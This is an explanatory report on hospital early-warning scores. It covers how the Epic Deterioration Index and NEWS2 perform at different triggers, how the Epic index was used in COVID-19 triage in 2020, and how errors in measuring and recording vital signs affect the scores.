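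The AUROC for American Indian and Alaska Native patients was no lower than for White patients. The index ranked them about as well, but a smaller share of those who deteriorated reached the trigger. Only 33 of their hospital stays involved a deterioration, so the estimate is very uncertain. Byrd and colleagues add that the hospitals may have moved White patients to intensive care sooner than equally ill American Indian patients, which would make an unbiased index look biased.

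The difference by age was larger. Sensitivity for patients under 60 was 0.56 times that for older patients, but positive predictive value was 1.56 times as high. Age is one of the index's inputs, so a younger patient probably needs more abnormal readings to reach the same score. A hospital with many young patients may therefore get fewer false alarms from a given trigger but miss more of the patients who deteriorate.

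#### Differences between hospitals

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled seven studies of the index and found an average AUROC of 0.79. The seven Yale hospitals supplied two-thirds of the admissions, so the pooled result is only partly independent confirmation of Yale's. The review did not include the Minnesota study in this pool.

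The average is a poor guide for any one hospital. Excluding results from COVID-19 patients, AUROCs ranged from 0.72 to 0.85, and nearly all of the variation reflected real differences between sites rather than chance. Even within Yale's system, the index scored 0.86 at one hospital and 0.73 at another, whose patients were the oldest of the seven groups. The review advises hospitals to run the index silently on their own patients first and to set their own triggers instead of relying on Epic's general guidance.

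### What a lower trigger costs

The Yale results for Epic's index show how much depends on the trigger. At 41, the index had a sensitivity of 51% and a positive predictive value of 6%. At 54, sensitivity fell to 24% and the positive predictive value rose to 14%. These percentages describe single scores drawn at random, not whole hospital stays. About 11 scores in every 1,000 preceded a death or a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, whereas 46 patients in every 1,000 deteriorated at some point in their stay. The same trigger therefore gives two sets of results:

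| | Alerts | Correct | False | Deteriorations missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Per 1,000 scores, trigger 41 | 89 | 6 | 83 | 5 |
| Per 1,000 scores, trigger 54 | 18 | 3 | 15 | 8 |
| Per 1,000 patients, trigger 41 | 335 | 38 | 297 | 8 |
| Per 1,000 patients, trigger 54 | 105 | 25 | 80 | 21 |

The bottom two rows count each patient once, however many times the score crossed the trigger. Lowering the trigger from 54 to 41 catches 13 more of the 46 patients who deteriorate but also flags 217 more who do not, which is about 17 extra false alarms for each additional patient caught.

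Whether that is a good bargain depends on how much harm a false alarm does. One way to make the judgement explicit is to calculate the net benefit:

*Net benefit = correct alerts − (w × false alerts)*

Here *w* is the harm of one false alarm as a fraction of the benefit of one correct alert. If a hospital thinks one correct alert is worth 30 false alarms, *w* is 1/30 and the lower trigger is better, 28 to 22. If it thinks one is worth only ten, the higher trigger is better, 17 to 8. A hospital with a dedicated outreach team might sensibly choose the lower trigger of 41, while one whose responders must leave their own patients to answer an alert might choose 54.

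This calculation overstates how many alerts are useful, because an alert counts as correct even if staff already knew how ill the patient was. Byrd and colleagues reviewed the records of 50 patients who had deteriorated and found no case that staff could clearly have prevented. In most cases, staff already knew the patient was critically ill or had moved the patient to intensive care for closer monitoring. The sample is small, but it suggests that a hospital should also ask how many of its alerts would give staff new information.

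Epic lets hospitals set a medium-risk and a high-risk trigger. Byrd and colleagues set the medium-risk trigger at 37.4 to catch half of all deteriorations, which gave a positive predictive value of 2.1%. A clinician would have to look at 48 scores above the trigger to find one that preceded a deterioration within 12 hours. One patient who stays above the trigger for 12 hours produces 48 scores, so the clinician would not necessarily be seeing 48 patients. The researchers set the high-risk trigger at 68.3, aiming for a positive predictive value of 10%, which was about the best the index could reasonably achieve. That trigger caught only 8% of deteriorations.

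The 11 hospitals of RWJBarnabas Health, in New Jersey, alert the response team at a score of 60 (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*). At Yale, a trigger of 54 caught 54% of the patients who deteriorated and a trigger of 65 caught 30%, so 60 would have caught a share between the two. Pennic describes a score above 60 as having a high positive predictive value. That is fair for death at any time during the stay, since 23% of patients with such scores died in hospital in the period before the alerts were introduced, but not for deterioration in the next 12 hours, which followed only 8% of scores at a slightly higher trigger in Minnesota.

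### NEWS2 at 5 and at 7

The same trade-off applies to NEWS2. *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* (Torvik, Nymo and colleagues, 2025) studied a 200-bed Norwegian hospital that uses the Royal College of Physicians' response rules. It checked whether patients had reached a score of 5 or 7 in the 24 hours before an unplanned transfer to intensive care or an intermediate unit. The table compares its results with those of the Birmingham study by Pankhurst and colleagues, which used each patient's first score of the day.

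| | Trigger 5 | Trigger 7 |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Norway, per 1,000 admissions** | | |
| Patients who reached the trigger | 184 | 88 |
| Transfers caught | 13 | 10 |
| Transfers missed | 8 | 11 |
| **Birmingham, per 1,000 patient-days** | | |
| First scores that reached the trigger | 53 | 15 |
| Deaths or intensive care admissions caught | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Deaths or intensive care admissions missed | 1.2 | 1.7 |

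The Norwegian rows are approximate because the transfers date from 2019 and the ward scores from 2022–23. In Birmingham, lowering the trigger from 7 to 5 produced about 87 extra alerts for each extra patient caught. The number is this high partly because Pankhurst and colleagues excluded patients with a decision against resuscitation, who accounted for 88% of the deaths outside intensive care. The Yale study did not exclude patients receiving palliative care. Counting expected deaths as outcomes makes a score look more accurate, but predicting those deaths does little for the patients a response team could save.

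Counting only the first score of the day also understates the work, because staff in Birmingham recorded an average of 4.5 scores per patient per day. When all scores are counted, 100 patients would generate about 38 alerts a day at a trigger of 5 and 13 at a trigger of 7. Pankhurst and colleagues estimated the staff needed if each review took an hour. If each patient who triggered was reviewed only once a day, a hospital with 500 inpatients would need the equivalent of 13 full-time clinicians at a trigger of 5, or between four and five at a trigger of 7. Reviewing every alert at a trigger of 5 would take 39. The one-hour figure comes from a single Dutch study of a team with critical care skills, so an ordinary ward doctor might well be quicker.

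Lowering the trigger further soon becomes impractical. Around the current thresholds, each gain of 10 percentage points in sensitivity doubled the number of alerts. A trigger of 2 would have caught 78% of the bad outcomes, but 39% of first scores reached it. Pankhurst and colleagues warn that reviewing so many alerts would take clinicians away from ward rounds and from patients who report new symptoms. These other ways of finding sick patients matter a great deal, because even a trigger of 5 misses more than half the bad outcomes.

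In the Norwegian records, NEWS tended to miss patients with internal bleeding or acute coronary syndrome, in which the heart muscle suddenly gets too little blood. A score of 5 or more preceded 64 of 75 transfers for respiratory failure and 34 of 41 for sepsis, but only 6 of 19 for internal bleeding and 2 of 15 for acute coronary syndrome. Chest pain adds nothing to a NEWS total, and patients can lose a lot of blood before their blood pressure falls. Lowering the trigger would be a poor remedy because it would also produce many more alerts for every other kind of patient.

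Many of the transferred patients who did reach 5 had scored at least that for days. Only 31% of all transfers involved a patient who had crossed the threshold within the past day, or might have, as some had no earlier scores for comparison. Torvik and colleagues think staff were most likely to have learned something new from NEWS in these cases. They also found that a quarter of all scores were 5 or more on the ward for lung, cancer and blood diseases, compared with 4% on the ward for orthopaedic and ear, nose and throat patients. A single trigger for the whole hospital therefore creates very different workloads for nurses on those two wards.

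### How treatment distorts measured accuracy

When staff answer an alert and prevent a patient from deteriorating, the alert counts as a false alarm. The more deteriorations they prevent this way, the lower the score's measured sensitivity and positive predictive value. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra treatment, and that a score flags 100 patients, including 20 of the 40. Its true sensitivity is 50% and its true positive predictive value is 20%. If staff respond to the alerts and prevent ten of those 20 deteriorations, the records will show 30 deteriorations, only ten of them flagged. Measured sensitivity falls to 33% and measured positive predictive value to 10%.

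A score can also look more accurate than it is when the outcome is a decision by staff. If a doctor sends a patient to intensive care because of a high score, the transfer counts as a correct prediction even if the patient would have been safe on the ward.

Both effects could have influenced the Yale comparison, because clinicians there could see the Rothman and Epic scores, while the researchers calculated the other four afterwards. Response nurses received mobile alerts at four of the seven hospitals. Edelson and colleagues found a similar pattern of results with and without those alerts, which makes a large distortion less likely. Running an index silently, as in Minnesota, removes the effect of the index itself, but not the effect of a nurse who notices that a patient is breathing fast and calls a doctor.

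*Complex models, marginal benefits*, a study of 2.16 million admissions to 15 Danish hospitals, tried to correct for treatment with propensity score weighting. This method uses the records to estimate how likely each patient was to be treated, then gives extra weight to untreated patients who resembled the treated ones. It can correct only for reasons for treatment that appear in the records, so a doctor's unrecorded hunch would still distort the results.

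After this correction, NEWS had an AUROC of 0.902 for death within 24 hours. A machine-learning model that also used blood results, age, sex and medical history reached 0.932. Its gain in net benefit was at most 1.8 more correctly identified deaths per 10,000 patients. Removing blood pressure and temperature from NEWS reduced net benefit by about as little, and would save staff roughly three minutes per set of observations.

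The Danish result does not necessarily contradict Yale's result for eCART, because the Danish researchers tested a different model and counted only deaths, which are rarer than transfers to intensive care. At the lower trigger, eCART's main advantage over NEWS was fewer alerts, and the value of that advantage depends on *w*. The Danish result is also weak support for giving up blood pressure readings, since a hospital wants to find a bleeding patient well before the last day of life.

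### Plans for the next NEWS

The Royal College of Physicians gave its NEWS2 report a review date of 2022 but does not appear to have published a third version yet. Some English researchers want to replace the score. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026) proposes an alternative on the grounds that NEWS2 produces many false positives and does not account for age, frailty or blood results.

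*Towards NEWS 3.0* (Harrison, Bedford and colleagues, 2024) proposes a smaller change. NEWS2 gives 2 points for extra oxygen whether a patient needs 2 litres a minute or 15, so a patient whose lungs are failing can need more and more oxygen while the total stays the same. This weakness became especially obvious during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Oxygen therapy in early warning scores* (Harrison, Tupper and colleagues) reports that most early-warning scores share it.

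The Oxford-led group had already reviewed 16 scores that grade the amount of oxygen a patient receives. On average, these predicted deterioration better than scores that don't grade it, but 15 of the 16 came from studies at high risk of bias. The group now plans to use records from four NHS trusts to add more oxygen points to NEWS2, leaving the points for pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure, temperature and consciousness unchanged. They will test the result by rebuilding the score from three trusts' records and trying it on the fourth, repeating this until they have tested it on each trust. They hope the College's NEWS development group will use the work as an example for NEWS3.

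The change may help ward staff less than the statistics suggest, because the College already advises them to call for help when a patient needs more oxygen, whatever the patient's total score. Extra oxygen points would also push more patients over the thresholds of 5 and 7, unless the College raised those thresholds. Harrison and colleagues plan to measure the new score's performance at both.

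## The Epic Deterioration Index in COVID-19 triage

In spring 2020, American hospitals began using the Epic Deterioration Index on COVID-19 patients before any peer-reviewed journal had published a test of it on any patients. Epic had trained the index on hospital stays from 2012 to 2016, so the training data included no COVID-19 patients. The index appealed to hospitals mainly because it was already in their record systems. Ron Li, the physician who led Stanford's test, said his team chose it for that convenience, according to *Stanford launches an accelerated test of AI* (2020), a report by the health news site STAT.

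By late April dozens of hospitals were using the index on COVID-19 patients, as STAT reported in *Hospitals use AI to predict Covid-19 patient decline, before knowing it works* (2020). The hospitals it named knew little about how accurate the index was for these patients:

| Hospital system | Evidence from its own COVID-19 patients | Use of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Parkview Health (Indiana and Ohio) | Nearly 100 cases | Closer monitoring, and transfers to a hospital with intensive care |
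| University of Michigan | About 200 cases | Monitoring on ward rounds and from a command centre |
| Confluence Health (Washington state) | A completed validation, according to Epic, which gave no results | Warning doctors that a patient was getting worse |
| ProMedica (Ohio and Michigan) | None reported | Not reported |
| Stanford | Too few cases to judge | Testing only |

Epic was more confident than some of its customers. At the start of April, a spokesperson said the company's own work showed that the model performed well on COVID-19 patients and needed no changes. On 22 April, Epic's *Artificial Intelligence Triggers Fast, Lifesaving Care for COVID-19 Patients* (2020) quoted a Confluence doctor who said the index was "helping save lives". Epic also said it had enlisted Stanford, among other organisations, to validate the index, but the surge Stanford expected did not come. In May, Li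 told KFF Health News that Stanford was not using AI to manage its COVID-19 inpatients (*Coronavirus Tests The Value Of Artificial Intelligence In Medicine*). By July, Stanford had moved the pilot to general patients, according to Vanian (2020).

In a second announcement, on 18 May, Epic (2020) said that 21 organisations were using the index for more than 16,000 COVID-19 patients and that a study at six health systems had found it effective. KFF Health News reported a stronger claim from the company, that data from those patients had validated the model. Using a score on patients does not test its accuracy, and the only independent study of the index then public was Michigan's, which was still a preprint.

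Parkview's main finding was that 75% of patients who scored between 38 and 55 eventually went to intensive care. Neither STAT nor Epic gives the percentage for patients outside that range, so the figure does not show that patients within it were at the highest risk. The Michigan team drew nearly the opposite lesson from its own patients, finding the index useful only near the ends of the scale. Karandeep Singh, a physician who worked on the evaluation, said that some patients stayed in the middle of the scale for days and then suddenly needed intensive care, while others with similar scores never did.

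### Monitoring, intensive care and discharge

The score was advisory, and hospitals most often used it to guide closer monitoring. Parkview's clinicians used the 38–55 range to help decide whom to watch more closely. At Michigan, clinicians considered the score together with physical examinations and other findings. Response teams there also used it when checking on patients, according to Reuter's investigation for MedCity News, *In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models*. Epic said its customers' staff could receive warnings on screen, in reports or on their phones. Neither Epic nor STAT says what staff at Confluence or ProMedica had to do when a warning arrived.

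Parkview's clinicians also used the score to help decide whether to move a patient from an outlying hospital to one with an intensive care unit. Doctors had no proven treatment for COVID-19 at the time, so a warning was useful because it let staff have a bed and a ventilator ready. Li insisted that Stanford would not set a score that automatically triggered a transfer or intubation. At most, a score would prompt someone to look at the patient more closely or gather more information. STAT and Epic describe no hospital where staff moved a patient to intensive care based on the score alone.

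Michigan also planned to use Epic's index to find patients well enough to leave the main hospital. In March 2020 its best-case forecast was three times as many patients as its 1,000 beds could hold, so it prepared a field hospital at an indoor running track for stable patients who still needed hospital care. Two weeks before the planned opening, it chose the index to help decide whom to send. The surge never reached that level, and Michigan never carried out the plan.

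### What the Michigan validation found

*Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model* (Singh, Valley and colleagues, 2021) was the first published independent validation of the index. It covered 392 hospital stays by COVID-19 patients admitted to ordinary wards at Michigan between 9 March and 20 May 2020. In 103 of them (26%), the patient needed intensive care or mechanical ventilation, or died. The AUROC, based on each patient's highest score before any such event, was 0.79.

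With the team's intensive care doctors, the researchers chose 68.8 as the cut-off for high risk. Their percentages imply roughly these numbers:

| Highest score | Deteriorated | Did not | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 68.8 or more | 40 | 14 | 54 |
| Below 68.8 | 63 | 275 | 338 |
| Total | 103 | 289 | 392 |

About three in four patients who reached the cut-off deteriorated, a far higher rate than most early-warning scores achieve, but the cut-off missed 61% of the patients who deteriorated. Its specificity was about 95%. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* lists it as 80%, which must be a mistake, because a specificity of 80% would fit the study's sensitivity and positive predictive value only if 59% of the patients had deteriorated.

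The median warning time was 24 hours, but a quarter of the warnings came less than an hour and a half before the patient deteriorated, and another quarter came more than three days before. The index could also change sharply after one new heart rate reading, because it uses only the latest value of each measurement. Singh told STAT that a patient's score might go from 70 to 30 to 40. The researchers therefore advised clinicians to check whether a patient had ever crossed a cut-off and not to rely on a single score.

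That advice makes the index steadier but also look more accurate. In *A Bold First Toe into the Uncharted Waters*, an editorial published with the study, Weissman (2021) pointed out that the positive predictive value was only 5.5% to 24% when the researchers judged each score by what happened over the following hours. A doctor who saw a score of 70 could expect the patient to deteriorate at some point during the stay, but probably not that day.

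Li had suggested that a rapid rise might matter more than a high score, so a patient who jumped from 20 to 80 in ten hours would be more worrying than one who stayed at 70 all day. The Michigan team tested this idea on 174 patients in the early version of its study, *Validating a Widely Implemented Deterioration Index Model Among Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients* (Singh, 2020). The score itself had an AUROC of 0.76, while its rate of change had an AUROC of only 0.68 over four hours and 0.67 over eight. The index fluctuates so much that much of its short-term change is probably noise.

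The high-risk cut-off in that early version was 64.8, and 80% of the patients who reached it deteriorated. When the study grew to 392 stays, the cut-off rose to 68.8 and the share of those patients who deteriorated fell to 74%. In both versions the researchers chose the cut-off and measured its accuracy on the same patients, which tends to overstate the accuracy. They asked other hospitals to test it before relying on it.

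It is also unclear who could see the scores. Singh and colleagues write that clinicians were "blinded to the score" because no clinical protocol used it. Yet STAT reported in April, while the study was still adding patients, that Michigan clinicians were using the score's cut-offs on their rounds. If they were, their responses to the score may have inflated its measured accuracy.

The index ranked patients by risk of deterioration about as well among Black patients as among White patients. Black patients accounted for 43% of the stays, but the samples were still too small to rule out bias.

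### Finding patients who could safely leave

When hospitals use a score to choose patients for discharge or a field hospital, false reassurance matters more than the false alarms that are the usual problem on wards. A false alarm leads to an extra bedside visit, whereas a falsely reassuring score could put a patient who is about to need a ventilator in a place without one. The most important measure is therefore the negative predictive value, the share of low-scoring patients who stay well.

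Singh and colleagues studied 286 patients who were still in hospital after 48 hours and had not yet deteriorated. Of those whose score had never gone above 37.9, 10% deteriorated later in their stay, compared with 19% of all 286 patients. The AUROC for identifying patients who would not deteriorate was only 0.65.

The paper reports 14 low-risk patients, or 13%, which cannot be right for a group of 286. The early version had 14 low-risk patients out of 109, which is 13%, so these figures were probably left over from it. The paper's other results imply that about 50 patients were below the cut-off and five of them deteriorated.

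Singh told Reuter that the team did not think 90% was enough to base a decision on, although the hospital would have considered using the cut-off if patients had far exceeded its capacity. That seems sensible, because a one-in-ten risk is too high to justify moving patients just to free beds but might be acceptable if the alternative were turning sicker people away.

A later Michigan study had more discouraging results. In *Augmenting existing deterioration indices with chest radiographs to predict clinical deterioration*, Mu, Jabbour and colleagues (2022) tested the index on 500 COVID-19 admissions from 2020. They averaged each patient's scores over the first 48 hours and looked for the largest low-risk group in which 90% would stay well. Epic's index placed only 0.7% of patients, or three or four people, in such a group. Adding a computer analysis of chest X-rays raised this to 6.1%. No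 cut-off on Epic's index could keep the negative predictive value above 95%.

For finding high-risk patients, the index had an AUROC of 0.631 in the same study, compared with 0.800 for MCURES, Michigan's own model. Mu and colleagues included only patients who needed extra oxygen, and they counted heated high-flow oxygen as deterioration. Those choices probably explain the gap between 0.79 and 0.631, since it is easier to distinguish a breathless patient from one who is breathing comfortably than to predict which of two breathless patients will get worse.

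Other hospitals built tools for deciding where patients should go. Mount Sinai in New York used an algorithm to identify patients who might be ready to go home within 72 hours, and one of its executives described the suggestions to KFF Health News as a "conversation starter". *Multisite implementation of a workflow-integrated machine learning system* describes a tool that showed emergency department doctors a risk level from 1 to 10 as they decided whether to admit a patient. It predicted whether the patient would need critical care within 24 hours or inpatient care within 72, which a doctor has to judge before sending somebody home. Epic's index predicts no more than 38 hours ahead, but a patient who moves to a field hospital has to stay well for the rest of the illness.

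### What a higher deterioration rate does to a trigger

*Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* (Cummings, Ansari and colleagues, 2021) compared Epic's index with PICTURE, a model the same researchers had developed at Michigan. Both models were trained on data from patients without COVID-19. In 607 COVID-19 hospital stays, PICTURE had an AUROC of 0.849 and Epic's index 0.803 when the researchers counted every score. When they counted only each patient's highest score, the gap widened to 0.895 versus 0.802.

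PICTURE had an advantage because it was trained on data from the hospital where the comparison took place. It also used the amount of oxygen a patient was receiving, while Epic's index has only a simpler item for oxygen requirement. When the researchers gave PICTURE only a yes-or-no oxygen item, it still outperformed Epic's index, but by less. In one patient they describe, oxygen went from 7 to 35 litres a minute in the hours before a transfer to intensive care. PICTURE crossed its alert threshold more than 12 hours before the transfer, but Epic's index never reached 64.8 and fell as PICTURE's score rose. PICTURE's developers chose this example, so it illustrates the weakness but doesn't show how common it was.

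Epic's index ranked COVID-19 patients about as well as other patients, with AUROCs of 0.802 and 0.803 based on highest scores. But 20.6% of the COVID-19 patients deteriorated, compared with 4.21% of the others, and that changes what a trigger means even if the index is equally good at ranking both groups. At a trigger of 64.8, Cummings and colleagues found a sensitivity of 44.8% and a specificity of 91.7% in COVID-19 patients. If both figures were the same on an ordinary ward, the results would be:

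| Per 1,000 patients, trigger 64.8 | COVID-19 patients | Other patients |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deteriorate | 206 | 42 |
| Correct alerts | 92 | 19 |
| False alerts | 66 | 80 |
| Deteriorations missed | 114 | 23 |
| Positive predictive value | 58% | 19% |
| Deteriorate despite staying below the trigger | 14% | 3% |

If a hospital had set this trigger using its ordinary patients, the alerts would be correct three times as often on a COVID-19 ward, but the hospital would also miss five times as many deteriorating patients there. Lowering the trigger would make sense if the response team could cope, because the hospital would detect about six times as many additional deteriorating patients per extra false alarm as on an ordinary ward. The last row matters for deciding where to place patients, because a score that is fairly reassuring in an ordinary patient is much less so in one with COVID-19.

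The same arithmetic applies in reverse after a surge. A hospital that kept a trigger because 58% of its alerts were correct in COVID-19 patients could expect only about 19% to be correct once its wards returned to normal. The real figures might differ, since COVID-19 could also have changed the index's sensitivity and specificity.

### Whether hospitals should have waited

The argument for using the index immediately was that hospitals expected to be overwhelmed and had nothing better. Testing a score normally takes months, and by then the surge would have passed. The index was already running, and Michigan had calculated it for every inpatient since late 2018. Mark Pierce, Parkview's chief medical informatics officer, told STAT that in such times "you really do the best you can with the numbers you have". Singh called it the best tool available to help with decisions, but no replacement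 for clinical judgement.

Eric Topol, a physician who writes about medical technology, called the use of an unvalidated tool "pandemic exceptionalism". Weissman argued that hospitals would not let their doctors prescribe a new drug with no data behind it and should hold prediction models to the same standard. He also thought that overstretched clinicians might rely on a score more than usual, which would make its errors more dangerous. Attention given to one patient, he added, may be taken from others on the ward. Epic responded to Topol by saying that the index was there to help clinicians, not to replace their judgement, but that defence is weaker when clinicians have little time to exercise judgement.

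Three large health systems, UC San Francisco Health, Duke Health and Dignity Health, told Reuter that they had chosen not to use risk-prediction models or other machine learning in their pandemic response. Duke's Erich Huang doubted that a model suited to one month's conditions would still suit the next month's.

NEWS was a partial alternative to Epic's index. It was free, public and simple enough to calculate by hand. In Cummings and colleagues' COVID-19 patients, NEWS had an AUROC of 0.773 based on highest scores, not far below the 0.802 of Epic's index, although the gap was wider when they counted every score. On wards without automatic calculation, however, NEWS would have meant more work for nurses.

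The argument for deploying a score before testing it is much stronger for monitoring than for discharge. If a high score brings a nurse to the bedside sooner, a mistake wastes a few minutes, provided staff do not watch low-scoring patients less closely. If staff use an untested score to discharge patients, it can do serious harm before anyone notices that it is wrong. Michigan's own results therefore justified its caution about the field hospital, and Mu and colleagues' findings strengthen the case for caution.

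Later studies supported Epic's claim that the index could rank COVID-19 patients about as well as other patients, at least at Michigan, where all of these validations took place. They also showed that locally built models could do better. *Early identification of patients admitted to hospital for covid-19* (Kamran, Tang and Otles, 2022) describes another Michigan model, which the researchers tested at 12 other hospitals as well as their own. According to Becker's Hospital Review, in *Michigan Medicine's disease prediction tool outperformed Epic's*, the model used nine patient characteristics and was more accurate than the index. By then the first surges were long over, so these models do not show that hospitals had a better choice in April 2020.

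None of the validation studies tested whether the index saved lives, because none compared patients whose clinicians saw the score with similar patients whose clinicians did not. Singh said in April 2020 that finding out would take a trial. That spring, NYU Langone Health was planning a trial of its own COVID-19 model. For four to six weeks, doctors would receive alerts for a randomly chosen half of the patients.

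## Measuring and recording vital signs near a threshold

Ward staff measure and record the vital signs behind every score, and mistakes at that stage are hard to spot later. With NEWS2, recording 20 breaths a minute instead of 22 lowers the score of the feverish man in the earlier example from 6 to 4, so it no longer triggers an urgent review.

### Late and incomplete observations

In *Impact of the coronavirus pandemic on the patterns of vital signs recording*, Kostakis, Smith and colleagues (2020) studied a large hospital in Portsmouth, England, where software shows staff when each patient's next observations are due. They called a set of observations late if it was overdue by more than a third of the planned interval, and missed if by more than two-thirds. If observations were due hourly, a set was late once 80 minutes had passed since the previous set, and missed after 100.

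Observations peaked at 6 a.m., 11 a.m. and 4 p.m., and between 8 and 11 p.m. Earlier research at the same hospital found similar peaks for patients at different levels of illness, which suggests that the timing often follows the ward's routine regardless of the score. Other research that Kostakis and colleagues cite found that staff kept to the schedule less well at night, at weekends and for patients with high scores. Patients with high scores need observations at shorter intervals, which are easier to miss.

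Software has not necessarily made staff more punctual in taking vital signs. *Effect of Digital Early Warning Scores on Hospital Vital Sign Observation Protocol* (Wong, 2024) reports on four Oxford hospitals that replaced paper charts with tablet computers in 2015 and 2016. The tablets added up the score and displayed the required response. In this stepped-wedge study, groups of wards switched at different times, so wards still using paper could serve as a comparison.

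Oxford then used its own Centile Early Warning Score (CEWS), and a total of 3 or more required new observations within an hour. After a patient's first score that high, the typical wait was 128 minutes with paper and 131 with tablets. Portsmouth would have counted observations that late as missed. The hospitals did not choose the order of the wards at random. The tablets also did not remind staff when the next set was due, so a system with reminders might do better. Nurses returned sooner to patients with higher scores, although the one-hour limit was the same for every total of 3 or more, so some of the delay was probably because nurses judged that certain patients could wait.

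Many sets are also incomplete. Jackson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *The quality of vital signs measurements and value preferences*, examined five million sets recorded at the same Oxford hospitals between 2016 and 2019. About 13% lacked at least one vital sign, most often temperature. *Vital sign assessment and nursing interventions in medical and surgical patients* reports that staff in four Australian hospitals had recorded a complete set every eight hours in 83% of 10,383 audits. If staff add up the points from an incomplete set, the total can be too low but never too high.

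Portsmouth's software requires staff to enter every vital sign. This prevents missing values, but Jackson and colleagues suggest that pressure to complete a set may lead staff to enter numbers they have not measured. In Oxford, staff typed each reading into a tablet by hand, and nothing checked that the number matched the one on the measuring device or that anyone had taken a reading.

The registered nurse who must act on the score may not have taken the readings. For *Critical Points of Risk in Registered Nurses' Use*, Nadaf, Bench and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 nurses at a London hospital and concluded that delegating observations to unregistered staff left nurses uncertain and delayed escalation.

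### Counting breaths

In many hospitals, breathing is the only vital sign that staff still measure by watching the patient, as Fogarty, Card and colleagues (2023) point out in *Error in respiratory rate measurement by direct observation*. Counting for a full minute is slow, so many staff count for 30 seconds and double the result, or for 15 seconds and multiply by four. Someone breathing 22 times a minute takes 11 breaths in 30 seconds, so doubling gives the right rate, but takes five and a half in 15 seconds. A nurse who counts five will record 20, which scores 0 on NEWS2, while one who counts six will record 24, which scores 2.

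In *Accuracy and interobserver-agreement of respiratory rate measurements by healthcare professionals* (2019), Latten, Spek and colleagues showed 448 Dutch clinicians and medical students five videos of a healthy volunteer breathing at a steady rate. Only 8% said they preferred to count for a full minute. When the true rate was 22 breaths per minute, which scores 2 on NEWS, 10% recorded a rate that scores 0 and 24% recorded one that scores 3. Across all five videos, errors changed the NEWS points in 18% of measurements, raising them more often than lowering them. (The abstract gives 37% for NEWS, but the results show that this figure belongs to the Modified Early Warning Score.) Breaths are probably harder to count in ward patients, who move, talk and breathe unevenly.

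Shorter breath counts are less accurate than longer ones. In a small Ugandan study from 2019, summarized in *Respiratory Rate Measurement Using Mobile Applications in Healthcare Settings*, 30-second counts gave the correct NEWS result 76% of the time and 15-second counts 51%. Estimating the rate instead of counting is also risky. *The accuracy and feasibility of respiratory rate measurements*, another small study, found that general practitioners detected 86% of patients breathing 22 or more times a minute when they counted, but 43% when they estimated.

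Gonem, Stones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of manual and automated respiratory rate measurements on hospital wards*, compared nurses' readings with those from a wearable sensor in 31 patients on respiratory wards in Nottingham. The sensor's readings formed a smooth bell-shaped curve, but 23% of the nurses' readings were exactly 20 breaths per minute and only 3% were 21. The researchers suspect that nurses estimated many of the rates instead of counting. The sensor often disagreed widely with the nurses and may itself have been wrong, so it was not a reliable standard for judging individual readings.

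The nurses' recorded respiratory rates peaked at 20 and 24, the highest rates before the NEWS2 score rises from 0 to 2 and then to 3. Nurses avoiding the extra points would produce these peaks, but so would nurses counting breaths for 15 seconds and multiplying by four. Doubling a 30-second count also rules out a reading of 21, because the result is always even. Further peaks at 16 and 28 would suggest short counts, because NEWS2 has no boundary at either number.

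Staff can count breaths more accurately without taking longer. On one American ward, managers put timers on the vital-signs carts and retrained assistants to count breaths while the automatic blood pressure cuff was running. According to *Improving respiratory rate accuracy* (2019), the share of readings within two breaths of a reference measurement rose from 36% to 58%, and the median time to take a set of vital signs fell.

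### How researchers detect bunching

Bunching means that staff record more values just on the non-triggering side of a threshold than the surrounding readings would predict. Economists use the term for similar patterns in other data, such as incomes that fall just inside a lower tax bracket. Kleinig, To and colleagues (2024), in *Vital sign measurements demonstrate terminal digit bias and boundary effects*, looked for it in 2.7 million readings from medical patients at a hospital in Adelaide, Australia. The hospital's chart set thresholds for more frequent observations, a medical review or an emergency team call. The researchers worked in four steps:

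1. They counted how often staff had recorded each value and plotted the counts as a histogram.
2. They fitted a smooth curve, an eighth-order polynomial, to estimate how common each value would be if staff favoured none. For pulse and blood pressure, they left out the two values on either side of each boundary so that any bunching would not distort the curve.
3. They added terms for even numbers and for multiples of five and ten, to allow for rounding.
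4. They tested whether values at the chart's boundaries were still more common than the curve and the rounding predicted.

Suppose the smooth curve predicts 1,000 readings of a systolic pressure of 100. Adelaide staff recorded even pressures about 19% too often and multiples of five about 35% too often. Because 100 is both, the expected number rises to roughly 1,540. If staff had recorded 1,700, the 160 above the expected number would be bunching.

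Kleinig and colleagues found more readings than expected at pulses of 60 and 99, the two ends of the chart's normal range. They found the same at a systolic pressure of 100 and a saturation of 95%, the lowest values that did not require more frequent observations. They found no excess at a breathing rate of 20, the top of the normal range, although staff recorded even breathing rates almost twice as often as odd ones.

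The excess at 99 is the best evidence that thresholds affect what staff record, because 99 is neither even nor round. The result for saturation is weaker because the researchers fitted that curve to only 21 possible values, from 80% to 100%, and staff may have given patients oxygen until they actually reached 95%. In a dataset this large, an excess can be statistically significant but very small. Kleinig and colleagues studied one hospital and did not test whether bunching harmed patients.

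### Even-numbered oxygen saturations

O'Driscoll, Bakerly and colleagues (2025), in *Even number bias in pulse oximetry measurements in hospitals in Denmark*, compared almost 12 million saturation readings from Denmark and the UK. About half of the readings should be even if staff and machines favour neither odd nor even numbers.

| Saturation readings | Share that were even |
|---|---:|
| Denmark, automated | 50.6% |
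| Denmark, entered by staff | 57.5% |
| UK, entered by staff | 59.7% |
| UK medical patients, entered by staff | 64.9% |
| UK medical patients receiving oxygen, entered by staff | 67.0% |

The automated readings split almost equally between odd and even numbers, so the preference for even numbers probably comes from how staff choose or enter the reading. Their reason is harder to tell. NEWS2's saturation bands begin at 92%, 94% and 96%, so a nurse who records 95% as 96% may prefer even numbers, but the change also lowers the patient's score by one point. British hospitals usually aim for a saturation of 94–98%, or 88–92% in patients at risk of retaining carbon dioxide. These limits are also even, so a wish to show that a patient is within the target range would produce the same pattern.

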